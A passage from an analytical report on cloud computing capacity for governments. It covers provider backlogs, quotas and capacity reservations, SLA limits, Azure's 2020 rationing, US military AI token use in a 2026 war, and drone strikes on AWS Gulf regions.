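The biggest customers avoid the queue by buying capacity before it is built. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Microsoft's backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, was $392 billion excluding that commitment. By June 2026 the backlog was $678 billion.

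On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, Hood said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion backlog, or roughly $280 billion. OpenAI's share had probably fallen slightly by June, because all of the backlog's growth in the spring quarter came from customers other than the companies that build the leading AI models.

Microsoft expects to fulfil about 30% of the backlog within twelve months. That is around $200 billion, nearly as much as the $214 billion its whole cloud business took in over the previous year. Some of these contracts are for office software rather than computing, so the comparison overstates how much capacity is already committed, but it suggests that Microsoft has little of the coming year's capacity left to sell. AWS's backlog was $578 billion in October 2026, according to 鲍, or more than three years of sales at the current rate. This is consistent with Jassy's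 remark that AWS had largely sold its big blocks of capacity through 2027.

AI developers make up a much smaller share of current sales. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the frontier model companies. A ministry looking for a few hundred ordinary machines today competes mostly with ordinary businesses. If it wants thousands of accelerators in 2028, it is bidding against a handful of companies that sign contracts worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The two markets overlap somewhat, since Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI was also Microsoft's largest customer for traditional computing on CPUs.

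Providers use some of the capacity left after these sales for their own products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant was getting chips before Azure customers. But Microsoft cut its own use in some places, and according to Insurance Journal it told some employees to close internal projects in regions that were short of capacity. It could also make exceptions in those regions for key customers who wanted more.

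So a full cloud still has some room for certain customers, and a large government department may well be one of them. But Microsoft doesn't publish how it ranks customers, so a department that relies on being a key customer won't find out where it stands until it asks for machines.

### Where the evidence is weak

Hood's statement that demand exceeds supply doesn't specify by how much. It would be true if Azure had sold 85% of its machines and kept the rest as a buffer, or if it had sold 99%. Executives also have a reason to stress supply, because blaming a lack of machines implies that the company would otherwise grow even faster. The sales figures make outright exaggeration unlikely, since customers kept buying whatever Microsoft added, but they don't show the size of the gap.

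They also don't show how much customers used the machines they had. Kilcioglu and colleagues found that many customers left rented machines on, and Workspot's advice in May 2026 encouraged this. In a grave emergency, a state might gain access to these idle machines by persuading or compelling the customers who hold them, but neither the state nor the provider's investors know how many there are.

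A failed request for machines doesn't prove that a region is full. In September 2025, weeks after MongoDB's trouble in East US 2, customers there again failed to get machines. Workspot's *Failure in Azure East US and East US2 region* (2025) reports that Microsoft found a performance fault in the system that decides where to place each machine. The fault was delaying requests in two zones.

Shortages also varied by region. Microsoft said in October 2025 that a majority of its US services and regions had room for existing customers to keep growing, but the statement did not cover new customers. Availability was much better outside the United States, according to Insurance Journal's sources, and many European regions were accepting new customers without restriction. The complaints about UK South came a few months later, so a state can't rely on last year's availability.

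Customers have tried to map cloud capacity themselves. Finn (2026) used an AI model to sort six months of social media posts for *EU Azure Regions Capacity*, which rated eight of the European Union's eleven Azure regions as stable and West Europe and Sweden Central as constrained. It listed no problems for Germany West Central, but a reader replied that his team had just had problems there for the second time in a month, and MongoDB had reported errors there the previous August. Finn acknowledged that the method was inaccurate but said customers have nothing better because Microsoft doesn't share a capacity map.

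Forums exaggerate shortages because people post when a machine fails to start and rarely when one starts normally. Official status pages can understate them. When British customers couldn't get Azure machines in March 2020, the public status page showed no fault, according to The Register's *'Azure appears to be full'* (2020), since a lack of free machines doesn't count as an outage. The actual shortage in any region is probably somewhere between what forums and status pages suggest, and a state that needs to know could ask the provider for its figures as a condition of a contract.

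### Whether the boom could end in a glut

A state that pays for reserved capacity now will have paid peak prices if the shortage is about to turn into a surplus. On the July 2026 call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. Hood answered that Microsoft would slow its purchases of processors, which are the largest cost, and could postpone construction, use spare machines for its own products, and sell to a wide mix of customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that everyone was reading about 1873, when a boom in American railway building ended in a financial crash. He expected ups and downs but no reversal of the long-term shift to AI.

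A few figures from October 2026 could be early signs of a turn. Microsoft's bookings, the contracts it signed during the quarter, were 12% lower than a year before, and its backlog stopped growing, at $677 billion, according to an unsigned market commentary, Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). But large commitments, including OpenAI's, had raised bookings by 112% in the year-earlier quarter, so bookings were still about 87% higher than two years before. Hood had also warned in July that the OpenAI contracts would make these figures volatile.

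Financing worries investors more. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in a single quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% after it reported the figure. The boom could therefore end because investors become unwilling to fund it, even while customers still want more machines. Construction would then slow and the shortage would last longer, which would be worse than a glut for a state without reserved capacity.

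If demand fell short of what the companies have built, the glut would help a state for a while. On-demand requests would succeed, and providers would be willing to sell reservations cheaply. But Hood plans to respond to a glut by not buying chips until demand catches up, so the spare capacity would shrink within a few years as the installed chips aged. A state could sign long contracts while prices were low, although governments tend to lose interest in reserves when supply is plentiful.

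A change in the market would probably show first in spot prices, which customers pay to rent accelerators at short notice, because long contracts keep their old prices until they expire. In July 2026 Hood cited spot prices as a sign that supply was still too small. Rising spot prices are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem, because more expensive memory raises the cost of each machine whether or not customers are waiting for capacity. But a provider with many idle machines would struggle to pass that cost on.

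The companies are planning for more growth. Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow 49–50% in the last quarter of 2026. Jassy expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Amazon said that its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027. But companies also made confident forecasts before 1873, so a state can't tell from today's whether 2028 will bring a shortage or a surplus. A one-year reservation would limit the state's loss if prices fell, but the state would have to renew it the following year, whatever the market conditions were.

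## What a cloud contract guarantees when capacity runs out

If a state has an ordinary cloud account, the provider doesn't promise that a machine will start. Some products reserve machines for the customer, but if the provider fails to supply them, the standard terms usually entitle the customer to only a partial refund of its fees.

### What happens to one request

Suppose an agency asks for 100 machines with eight accelerators each in one availability zone. The provider's software first checks the agency's quota. If the quota is 40 machines, the request fails even if the zone is half empty. If the quota is large enough, the software looks for free machines of that type in the zone. If it finds too few, the provider can take back pre-emptible machines. This helps only if enough are of the right type and in the right zone, and other customers may be asking for the same ones. The agency's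 machines then start, or it receives an error message.

A quota gives a customer permission to ask for machines, but the provider doesn't set any aside. A provider with 100,000 accelerators could give 1,000 customers a quota of 200 each and so permit twice as much use as it can supply. On ordinary days this causes no problem, because few customers use their whole quota. Under the terms for free Azure accounts, reproduced in Licensing School's *Azure Purchasing Models Licensing Guide* (2026), quotas "do not guarantee sufficient resources". An agency should still get a large quota before an emergency, because raising one can take time. Microsoft has been reviewing every quota request for its UK South region by hand, according to Van Der Linde's *Azure UK South Capacity Pressures & How to Protect Your Workloads*.

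Customers can't reliably find out beforehand whether machines are free. *Azure VM Provisioning Failure Due to Real-Time Capacity Constraints (SkuNotAvailable Issue)* (Sharma, 2026), a developer's post from April, describes an automated system that looked up which machine sizes Azure offered in a region, set up a network and an address, and then requested the machine. The request often failed after two or three minutes because the region had run out. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied that this was expected. The list shows which sizes a region supports, and Azure has no tool that shows how many machines are free at that moment.

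The moderator suggested requesting a capacity reservation first, because the request fails immediately if no machines are available. An agency could run the same test as a drill by requesting a reservation of the size it would need in an emergency and deleting it if Azure grants it. This would cost little, but a success in March wouldn't show that the machines would still be available in June.

### What each product holds

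With on-demand capacity, the provider reserves nothing for the customer, who pays only once a machine is running. Most discount commitments don't reserve capacity either. According to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, savings plans and "reserved instances" bought for a whole region reserve no capacity, although a reserved instance bought for a single zone does. In Azure, no reserved instance guarantees capacity, but customers can choose an option called "capacity priority", which improves their access without guaranteeing it.

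A cloud "reservation" can be a discount that holds no capacity. In *Allocation failed for insufficient capacity in the region*, Josh (2026) describes stopping his Azure machine and finding no capacity when he tried to restart it the next day. He bought a reservation for that size of machine and got the same error. A volunteer on the forum explained that he had bought only a discount. Government departments can make the same mistake on a larger scale, since a procurement record might list hundreds of "reserved" machines when the provider is holding none.

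A capacity reservation holds machines of one type for as long as the customer keeps paying. AWS and Google hold them in a single zone, while Azure customers can choose a zone or let Microsoft place the machines within the region. All three charge the same price for a reserved machine whether or not it is running, but a customer can add a commitment discount. A state that is sure it wants a reserve for at least a year can therefore hold one for less than the full on-demand price.

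A reservation's settings also affect which machines can use it. By default, any matching machine in an AWS account runs inside the reservation, so an agency's routine work could fill the capacity it was saving for an emergency unless the agency restricts the reservation to particular uses. On Azure, a machine uses the reservation only if the customer has named it in the machine's settings. According to Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation*, at least in early 2025, only the subscription (the billing account) that created a reservation could use it, so two ministries with separate subscriptions could not have shared one. AWS and Google allow some sharing, in Google's case among up to 100 projects within one organisation.

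Capacity reservations are least available for the most powerful accelerators. Microsoft's early 2025 list of machines that customers could reserve excluded the ND series, Azure's machines for large AI systems. AWS accepts reservations for a future date for some machine families, but not for the P family, which includes its H100 machines. Google's ordinary reservations exclude several of its newest accelerator machines. Google takes requests for a future date for some slightly older ones, but warns that it will probably decline them unless the customer has spoken to its sales staff first.

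For these accelerators, AWS and Google sell dated blocks, which are reservations with a fixed start and end. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes blocks of up to 64 machines that can start within 30 minutes, if AWS has one to offer, or up to eight weeks later. The customer can't cancel or move a block. It also pays the whole price up front, according to Yun on AWS's news blog. On the last day, AWS begins shutting the machines down at 11:00 UTC, so an agency whose emergency is continuing needs to buy an extension before then.

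One organisation can hold at most 256 machines in AWS blocks on any date. With eight H100s in each machine, that is 2,048 accelerators, about 40% of the 5,000 a state might want for a thirty-day emergency. Holding all 256 machines for thirty days would cost about $5.8 million at the $31.46 an hour per machine that Sochat and Milroy recorded. AWS also offers blocks in GovCloud, its separate regions for US government work, but only for two types of Nvidia machine, and the western region has only one of them.

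Google has two kinds of dated block. Customers can book the smaller kind themselves from a calendar of available dates, and Google approves a valid request within a minute. They arrange the larger kind through their account team. It has no fixed limit on size or length, so it is the closest standard product to a national reserve. Google Cloud's *Choose a reservation type* gives the terms of both, and the six-month figure for AWS blocks comes from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML is now available* (2025).

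| Product | Machines held | Longest duration | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand capacity | None | Not applicable | Hourly rate while running |
| Azure reserved instance, AWS savings plan or regional reserved instance | None | One or three years | Discounted rate |
| AWS zonal reserved instance | One type, in one zone | One or three years | Discounted rate |
| Capacity reservation (AWS, Azure, Google) | One type, in one zone (or one region in Azure) | Until the customer cancels | Hourly rate, used or not |
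| AWS capacity block | Up to 64 accelerator machines a block, 256 in total | Six months | Whole price in advance |
| Google calendar booking | Up to 80 GPU machines a request | 90 days | Up to 53% off |
| Google block through the account team | No fixed limit | As agreed | Standard rate, less any commitment discount |

A customer can reserve machines only if they are free when it books, according to Google Cloud's *About reservations* and AWS's *CreateCapacityReservation*. In a long shortage, a state may therefore be able to book only for a date months away.

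### What the provider pays if machines don't start

A cloud provider's best-known promise is uptime, the share of the month in which a machine is reachable. In its service level agreement for online services, Microsoft (2025) promises 99.99% uptime for machines spread over two or more zones. This covers only the time after at least two of the customer's machines, in different zones, have started and before the customer shuts them down. A provider could therefore refuse every new request for machines in a region for a week and still meet its uptime target.

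For a single machine, Microsoft measures uptime over the whole month, but it excludes downtime caused by operations that the customer initiates, such as starting, restarting or adding machines. It notes that these operations "by their nature include capacity constraints". If an agency switches a machine off overnight and can't start it in the morning, it has no claim. The exclusion doesn't apply where Microsoft has explicitly promised that a machine will start, as it does with a capacity reservation. Microsoft also says in a blog post that machines with a reservation get priority over those without one when they start.

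Microsoft pays refunds as service credits, which it takes off the customer's bill. Its reservation page gives an example in which a customer has reserved five machines and two fail to start. One is unavailable for 15 minutes, so its uptime for the month is 99.97% and the customer gets no credit for it. The other is unavailable for a total of 55 minutes, so its uptime is 99.87% and the customer gets a 10% credit. When the customer waits 20 minutes before trying again, Microsoft counts only 15 of those minutes as downtime. An agency that wants its credit therefore has to keep requesting machines throughout the shortage and record each attempt.

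Microsoft caps credits at the month's fee for the affected service, excludes lost revenue and other losses, and makes credits the customer's only remedy. The *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* also limits customers to the remedies it lists unless they have agreed otherwise. When a customer claims for individual machines, AWS asks for their identification numbers, and a machine that never started wouldn't have one.

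A refund would cover little of a state's losses in an emergency. Suppose an agency reserves 500 accelerators at $4 an hour and can't use any of them for thirty days. Microsoft's cap would limit its recovery to $1.44 million. If each missing accelerator-hour costs the state $50, as in the earlier example, the loss is $18 million. The provider's main reasons to honour a reservation are that it has already set the machines aside and that breaking its word would damage its reputation.

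War weakens even this promise, because Microsoft's service levels do not apply to problems caused by factors outside its reasonable control, such as natural disasters, war, terrorism and government action. This force majeure exclusion covers every service level in the document, including the one for capacity reservations. If a missile destroys the data centre, Microsoft owes the customer no credit. The exclusion may not apply when a war causes a region to fill up. Microsoft could argue that the war caused the shortage, and a customer could answer that Microsoft chose how many machines to install and how many to sell. Customers would probably also get no credit if a state ordered Microsoft to hand over their machines, since that is government action.

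Many agreements also contain a vaguer promise, which obliges the provider only to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to make capacity available, according to Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity*, a law firm's guide for customers. The phrase has no single legal definition, but it broadly means the effort a sensible company would make without sacrificing its own interests. AWS China once used it in a promise to keep each machine running for at least 90% of every hour. In a shortage, a provider could meet this standard by speeding up deliveries of new servers. It would be unlikely to have to buy spare machines at a loss or take them from another paying customer.

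Morgan Lewis also warns that providers often keep broad rights to move resources between customers and to prioritize some workloads. It advises customers to check that force majeure clauses don't excuse predictable shortages. By 2026 a provider would find it hard to argue that an accelerator shortage was unforeseeable, though it could still claim force majeure because of a war.

A government spending hundreds of millions of dollars can ask for better terms than these. Morgan Lewis' follow-up, *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts*, suggests specifying what capacity the customer is buying, whether the provider may reallocate it and what happens if it doesn't arrive. A state's contract would name the type and number of accelerators, the zones and the delivery time. The state would also want compensation for the cost of replacement machines instead of a refund. But in 2026 providers had other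 customers queueing for the same accelerators, so they had little reason to accept more liability without a higher price.

### Why one zone is not enough

Most capacity reservations are for a single zone, so a fire or an attack that destroys the zone also destroys the reserved capacity. The agency then has no priority for machines in the other zones, just as demand for them jumps. It might not get a credit either, because Microsoft excludes failures at a single data centre when the customer's network connection depended on that location alone.

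The 50% margin that AWS recommends for running machines therefore applies to reservations too, so an agency that needs 300 machines has to reserve 450 across three zones. If they are eight-accelerator machines at $31.46 an hour, the extra 150 cost about $41 million a year, and more at the on-demand rate. To survive the loss of the whole region, the agency would need another 300 in a different region, which would double the cost of reserving the original 300.

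### How Microsoft rationed Azure in 2020

When capacity runs out, someone has to decide who gets the next free machine. The best-documented case is Azure in the spring of 2020, when much of the world began working from home because of the pandemic. Microsoft announced its priorities over the weekend of 21–22 March, according to Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft prioritizes new cloud capacity for health and emergency management services* (2020).

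Microsoft wrote that if any region ran short, new capacity would go first to first responders, health and emergency management services, critical government infrastructure, and the core functions of Teams, its video-calling and chat service, for remote workers. Within days, customers in Britain and northern Europe reported failures. Petri's *Microsoft Azure European Regions Starting to Hit Capacity Limits* quotes a user whose machine failed to start with the message "Allocation failed".

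On 29 March Microsoft (2020) disclosed that it had limited its free offers and restricted new subscriptions' use of certain resources. New customers could ask for an exception, and Microsoft advised those it couldn't help at once to try another region. It named seven regions, including UK South and both of its main European ones, where the success rate for starting some types of machine had fallen below the usual 99.99%. It did not give the lower rate, saying only that most attempts still worked. Tech Monitor's *Microsoft Azure capacity crunch* quotes a free-trial user who found on 1 April that nearly every machine was greyed out in every region he tried.

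Existing customers kept their quotas. Microsoft restricted new subscriptions so that it could keep meeting those commitments, according to its *Update #3* (2020), published on 23 April. The company normally keeps spare capacity in each region, ready for almost immediate use, and more hardware in warehouses that it can ship to busy regions. These buffers had been enough for local surges, such as those after natural disasters, but this time demand rose in Asia and very soon afterwards in Europe.

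By then Microsoft was lifting the limits on free accounts in several regions, and it expected to clear the backlog of quota requests in almost all regions within a few weeks. The restrictions therefore lasted at least three and a half weeks, and for some customers probably into May. Meanwhile Microsoft installed servers around the clock and rewrote parts of Teams to use less computing power. It later said it had also moved Xbox gaming out of busy data centres in Britain and Asia to free machines for other customers.

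Microsoft gave priority to hospitals, emergency services, and other customers that provided critical services. Jeremy Hollett, an Azure engineering manager, compiled a worldwide list of these customers, which included first responders, government agencies, energy companies that supplied hospitals, shops selling essential goods, and banks processing loans to small businesses. Microsoft automatically approved their requests for more capacity, reserved some capacity for first responders, and monitored the services on the list day and night. RapidDeploy, whose software American emergency call centres use, reported no problems getting new systems running.

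### Whether governments get priority without a contract

In 2020 a provider put public services first although no contract obliged it to. Insurance Journal reported that Microsoft also made exceptions for key customers in full regions in 2025. In CIO New Zealand's *Just think, what if there was a run on resources*, Gartner analyst Elias Khnaser had predicted that after a large disaster AWS would switch off pre-emptible machines, cut its own use and ask customers to shut down work that could wait. Providers have their own reasons to favour public services, because large government departments are valuable customers and turning away an ambulance service could damage a provider's reputation.

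But Microsoft wrote the priority list and decided who belonged on it. A military headquarters or an intelligence agency might have counted as critical government infrastructure, but Microsoft didn't mention either. It put Teams in the top group alongside emergency services. This was reasonable because many governments were using Teams to keep working, but it also protected one of Microsoft's fastest-growing products while other businesses couldn't start their own machines. No outside body checked how Microsoft applied its criteria, and nearly all the evidence that priority customers did well comes from Microsoft.

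The priority was also limited because Microsoft's criteria were for new capacity. Its statements describe efficiency savings, extra servers and the relocation of its own work, but not taking machines from paying customers. These measures were enough in 2020 because much of the extra demand was for video calls and virtual desktops, and because the factories that made the hardware recovered within weeks. A state that suddenly wanted 5,000 accelerators in 2026 would be asking for machines that other companies had booked years ahead. Priority for free machines would achieve little if there were none, and the provider would have to break other contracts to do more.

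A provider may also have several governments on its list. During the pandemic, a British hospital and an Italian one could both get help because they mostly used different regions and needed modest amounts of capacity. But two defence ministries on opposite sides of a dispute might want the same region's accelerators in the same week, and the provider's home government might try to use legal powers to get access first.

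Informal priority is therefore most useful to a department that needs ordinary machines, already has a quota and uses a provider that knows the department's work. It would have been the only kind of priority available on Azure in March 2020, since Microsoft announced a preview of capacity reservations only in 2021, in *Guarantee capacity access with on-demand capacity reservations now in preview*. The reservations reached Azure's US government cloud in April 2024 (Tarannum91, 2024, *On Demand Capacity Reservation is now available in Azure for US Government*). An agency that relies on informal priority today can at least ask the provider whether it is on a priority list and who would approve an urgent request at night. To get a right to machines that other customers are using, it has to pay for a standby agreement.

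## What war does to the demand for compute and to its supply

Before a state pays for the right to use other customers' machines, it needs some idea of how many machines a war would require and how many would still work. The war in Iran, which began in late February 2026, provides evidence on both. The US military's use of AI rose steeply within weeks, and Iranian drones disabled much of Amazon's cloud in the Gulf.

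### How much AI the US military used

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that brings intelligence from many sources onto one screen and helps staff choose and check targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data system had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He said the number of users had quadrupled and "daily AI data consumption" had risen eightfold (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

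At the AI+ Expo, an industry event, Stanley said that the 13,000 strikes took 38 days and that "agentic workflows" had used 894 million tokens a day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word, that an AI model reads or writes. In an agentic workflow, the model carries out several steps of a task without waiting for a person. Stanley also said at the Expo that network utilisation had quadrupled, whereas in his testimony he had said that users had quadrupled, so the official figures are inconsistent about what was counted.

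A Pentagon spokesperson gave a much larger number, telling Breaking Defense (2026) that Maven had used about 20 billion tokens in one day and that peak daily use had risen by 4,425%. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), an American think tank, repeated the same two figures in August to argue for a national compute reserve, so its report doesn't independently confirm them.

| Measure | Change | Level reached | Who gave it |
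|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4 times as many | More than 50,000 on Maven | Stanley |
| Daily AI data consumption | 8 times as much | Not given | Stanley |
| Tokens in agentic workflows | Not given | 894 million a day | Stanley |
| Tokens on the peak day | Up 4,425% | About 20 billion | Pentagon spokesperson |
| Classified use, month on month | Up 89% | Not given | Pentagon spokesperson |
| Unclassified use, month on month | Up 38% | Not given | Pentagon spokesperson |

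The 20 billion tokens are 22 times Stanley's 894 million, but Stanley gave a daily rate for agentic work alone, while the spokesperson gave the busiest day for all of Maven. "Data consumption" could also mean the volume of images and signals the software took in, rather than tokens. A rise of 4,425% means use reached about 45 times its earlier level, so the previous peak was around 440 million tokens a day.

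Some of this growth would probably have happened without a war. Classified use of Maven rose by 89% in a month, a large increase but far less than 45-fold. Staff who had used the system for years may have started using its newer text-based tools around the time the fighting began. The Pentagon hasn't published monthly figures from before the war, so outsiders can't separate the two causes.

Military demand also varied within the campaign. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) quotes a court filing in which Stanley wrote that the Pentagon had used Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is 500 a day, compared with an average of about 340 over the 38 days. The filing supported xAI in a dispute over permits, so Stanley had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

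### How many accelerators 20 billion tokens need

Twenty billion tokens a day is about 231,000 a second. If one accelerator processes 1,000 tokens a second, an illustrative figure, about 231 accelerators could do the work. Stanley's 894 million tokens would need about ten.

The real speed depends on the model, the chip and how quickly users want their answers. NVIDIA says a megawatt of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, can handle at most 180,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the peak day would have needed about 1.3 megawatts. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a megawatt powers about 700 of them. Each would then handle about 250 tokens a second, a quarter of the illustrative speed, and the peak day would have needed about 920 accelerators.

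That assumes the work is spread evenly over 24 hours. If the busiest hour had three times the average load, the military would have needed nearly 2,800 accelerators to keep up. But a model reads text much faster than it writes it, and agents read a lot, so the true figure could be well below 920. A range from a few hundred to about 3,000 seems reasonable.

This is small by commercial standards. At its October 2026 pace, Amazon would install 2,800 AI chips in about eleven hours. Signal65's *Governing AI Economics* (2026) cites Google's statement that it processed about 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025, a rate at which 20 billion tokens would take under two minutes. The paper also cites industry reports that the telephone company AT&T reached 27 billion tokens a day, more than Maven did at its peak.

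Token counts leave out some of the computing, however. A model that searches satellite photographs for missile launchers may use many accelerators without producing any text, and Stanley gave no measure of that. The military also has to store and move the images. The token figures are therefore a minimum for the compute the campaign used, and they are little help in estimating the total.

### Whether the military lacked compute or accredited compute

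Stanley told the Expo that compute was a bottleneck and that the Pentagon was looking for more "in every classification level". If the token estimate is roughly right, the United States as a whole had plenty of accelerators for this war. The military could still run short, because it can process secret data only in accredited facilities and only with models approved to run there.

Several details suggest that accredited capacity was the tighter limit. Classified use grew more than twice as fast as unclassified use. Stanley had just announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks, and he spoke of removing slow approvals as well as adding capacity. An unaccredited commercial data centre with 3,000 free accelerators would have been little help on the first night, which is why proposals for standby agreements include accrediting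 sites in peacetime.

But Stanley mentioned every level of classification, and unclassified military work can also run out of machines because it shares nearly full clouds with everyone else. He described a fear of falling behind but did not report that a lack of machines had delayed any strike or analysis. The Pentagon was then asking Congress for nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure, so it had a reason to emphasise scarcity. Without public figures for how many classified accelerators it had and how busy they were, a shortage of accredited compute is only the more plausible of the two explanations.

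Total compute could matter in a larger war. Twenty billion tokens a day among 50,000 users is 400,000 each. That is plausible for staff with agents working for them, since Breaking Defense puts a heavy chatbot user at up to 250,000 a day. Stanley wants to extend these tools to more than three million people in the department. At the same rate, they would use 1.2 trillion tokens a day, which would take about 77 megawatts of Hopper chips, or some 55,000 accelerators. This is an upper limit for text, because most of them would never work like a targeting cell in a war. But even a tenth of it would take about 5,500 accelerators, nearly as many AI chips as Amazon installs in a day.

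The size of the jump also makes a reserve hard to plan. An official who reserved twice the earlier peak of 440 million tokens would have covered about 4% of the busiest day. The shortfall was cheap to fill because use started at five accelerators, or perhaps twenty. If peacetime use grows to thousands of accelerators before the next war, even a fivefold jump would be expensive.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

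AWS has three regions in the Middle East, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March 2026, "objects" struck a data centre in one of the UAE region's three availability zones, creating sparks and fire, according to AWS's public event log (AWS, 2026). Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, and AWS told customers to start replacement machines in the other two zones.

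At 16:59 UTC, about four and a half hours after the strike, AWS warned that demand in those two zones had risen and that customers might have to wait longer, try again or choose another type of machine. The outage in one zone had caused a shortage in two neighbouring zones that were working normally.

Early the next day another UAE zone lost power. At 06:46 UTC on 2 March, AWS announced that customers could not start new machines anywhere in its UAE region. A zone in Bahrain had gone down about an hour before. AWS did not name the cause until that night, when it said drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and another drone had landed close to the Bahrain facility.

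The known damage to computers in the first days was modest. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, citing Business Insider, reports that one UAE data centre had more than an inch of water and lost over a dozen racks of cloud servers. The same report says the other UAE site shut down after an indirect impact and a small fire, whereas Amazon said both sites were hit directly. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that one site lost 14 racks and that cooling systems failed. The surviving machines still needed power, cooling, dry floors and the authorities' permission before they could be switched on.

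What happened in the undamaged zone may matter most to a state with a reserve. Machines already running there kept running, but nobody could start new ones, and on 3 March AWS was still restricting launches until it had repaired its basic services and had enough capacity. The storage service that most applications depend on was also failing, because AWS had designed it to survive the loss of only one zone. A government with idle reserved machines in the undamaged zone might not have been able to start them or read the data they needed.

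Customers also acted on outdated advice. Red Hat, a software company that runs a service on AWS, was still telling customers to move their work to another zone at 13:37 UTC on 2 March, according to its *AWS Outage* (2026). AWS had said nearly seven hours earlier that the region could accept no new machines. Red Hat began recommending other regions, ideally in Europe, at 17:52. An agency that gets its cloud through a contractor could face a similar delay.

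### Who recovered, and where they went

AWS advised customers on 2 March to recover from backups in other regions, and several well-known Gulf companies quickly did. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Dubai, moved its services to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*, published a few days after the strikes, reported that Careem, the delivery service Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay were working again. EnterpriseAM, which had also been on AWS, came back online after moving to another region and restoring some lost data by hand from its office systems.

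The app and contact centre of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank were still down when EnterpriseAM published its report, which doesn't explain why. But according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), data-residency rules required many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country, so they could not lawfully move to a working region abroad and had to wait for repairs. These organisations provide some of the services a government most wants to keep running in a war.

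Repairs took far longer than AWS first expected. On 1 March it thought recovery was hours away, on 2 March it said at least a day, and on 30 April it said several months. The UAE region could no longer support customers' applications reliably, the Bahrain region was unavailable, and AWS had suspended billing in both.

AWS's Bahrain region had got worse in the meantime. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) covered a Reuters report of renewed disruption on 24 March, and AWS later said that damage to another zone in April had made the whole region unavailable. Most customers had left by then. AWS had posted nothing on its public log since 3 March and wrote to customers directly instead, so people without an account there could not follow the decline.

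On 15 September AWS said that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to fail. It was still trying to recover the rest of the UAE region, where it now listed all three zones as affected. AWS promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027 and on the UAE in the "coming months". In November it still listed both regions as disrupted in its log.

Moving thousands of customers could have filled the regions that received them, as seems to have happened on a smaller scale in Azure's eastern US regions in 2025, but none of the accounts of the recovery describes a shortage in Europe, Asia or the United States. Within ten hours, AWS widened its advice from "ideally in Europe" to a choice of three continents. This would have spread the load, but AWS told customers to choose among them based on their needs for speed and data residency.

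The Gulf regions were probably too small for their displaced work to cause trouble elsewhere. Tech Newsday reports that AWS waived its March charges in the region, an estimated $150 million, or about 1% of what AWS earned in a month during the quarter to September 2026. Much of the displaced work was also ordinary apps and databases, which run on the more plentiful kinds of machine. If a war destroyed a region the size of Northern Virginia, or if the displaced work all needed H100s, the receiving regions might not absorb it so easily.

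The surge in American demand and the loss of capacity in the Gulf affected different customers. Stanley told Congress that Iran had targeted commercial data centres in both countries, but he didn't claim that the strikes had interrupted Maven. The United States could fight while most of its data centres were on the other side of the world. A smaller country under attack would need more compute while it was losing its own data centres.

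### How much spare capacity survives one lost zone, or two

If a service needs N machines and spreads them over n zones, surviving the loss of k zones requires

machines held = N × n / (n − k)

A service that runs in three zones and must survive the loss of one has to hold 1.5 times the capacity it needs, which is the 50% margin AWS recommends. If two zones fail, as in the UAE, the remaining zone has to carry the full load alone. To prepare for that, the service needs enough machines in every zone to meet its whole requirement, which is three times what it needs, or 200% extra.

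The table applies this to the earlier example of 300 machines with eight accelerators each, at $31.46 an hour per machine.

| Arrangement | Machines held | Extra | Yearly cost of the extra | Largest loss it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region, 100 in each of three zones | 300 | None | None | None |
| One region, 150 in each zone | 450 | 50% | $41 million | One zone |
| One region, 300 in each zone | 900 | 200% | $165 million | Two zones |
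| Two regions, 300 in each | 600 | 100% | $83 million | One whole region |
| Three regions, 150 in each | 450 | 50% | $41 million | One whole region |

Spreading machines over several regions costs less than putting them all in one. A workload that needs 300 machines can survive the loss of two zones in a region if it has 900 machines in that region, or 300 in each of two regions. The second option costs half as much extra and also covers the loss of a whole region, as happened in Bahrain. A rule that keeps a ministry's data in a country with one cloud region therefore doubles the extra cost of surviving the loss of two zones, and leaves the ministry with no cloud backup if the region is lost. A second region only helps if it is out of range of the same attack. A UAE customer with a backup in Bahrain would have been protected in March but would have lost that backup by May.

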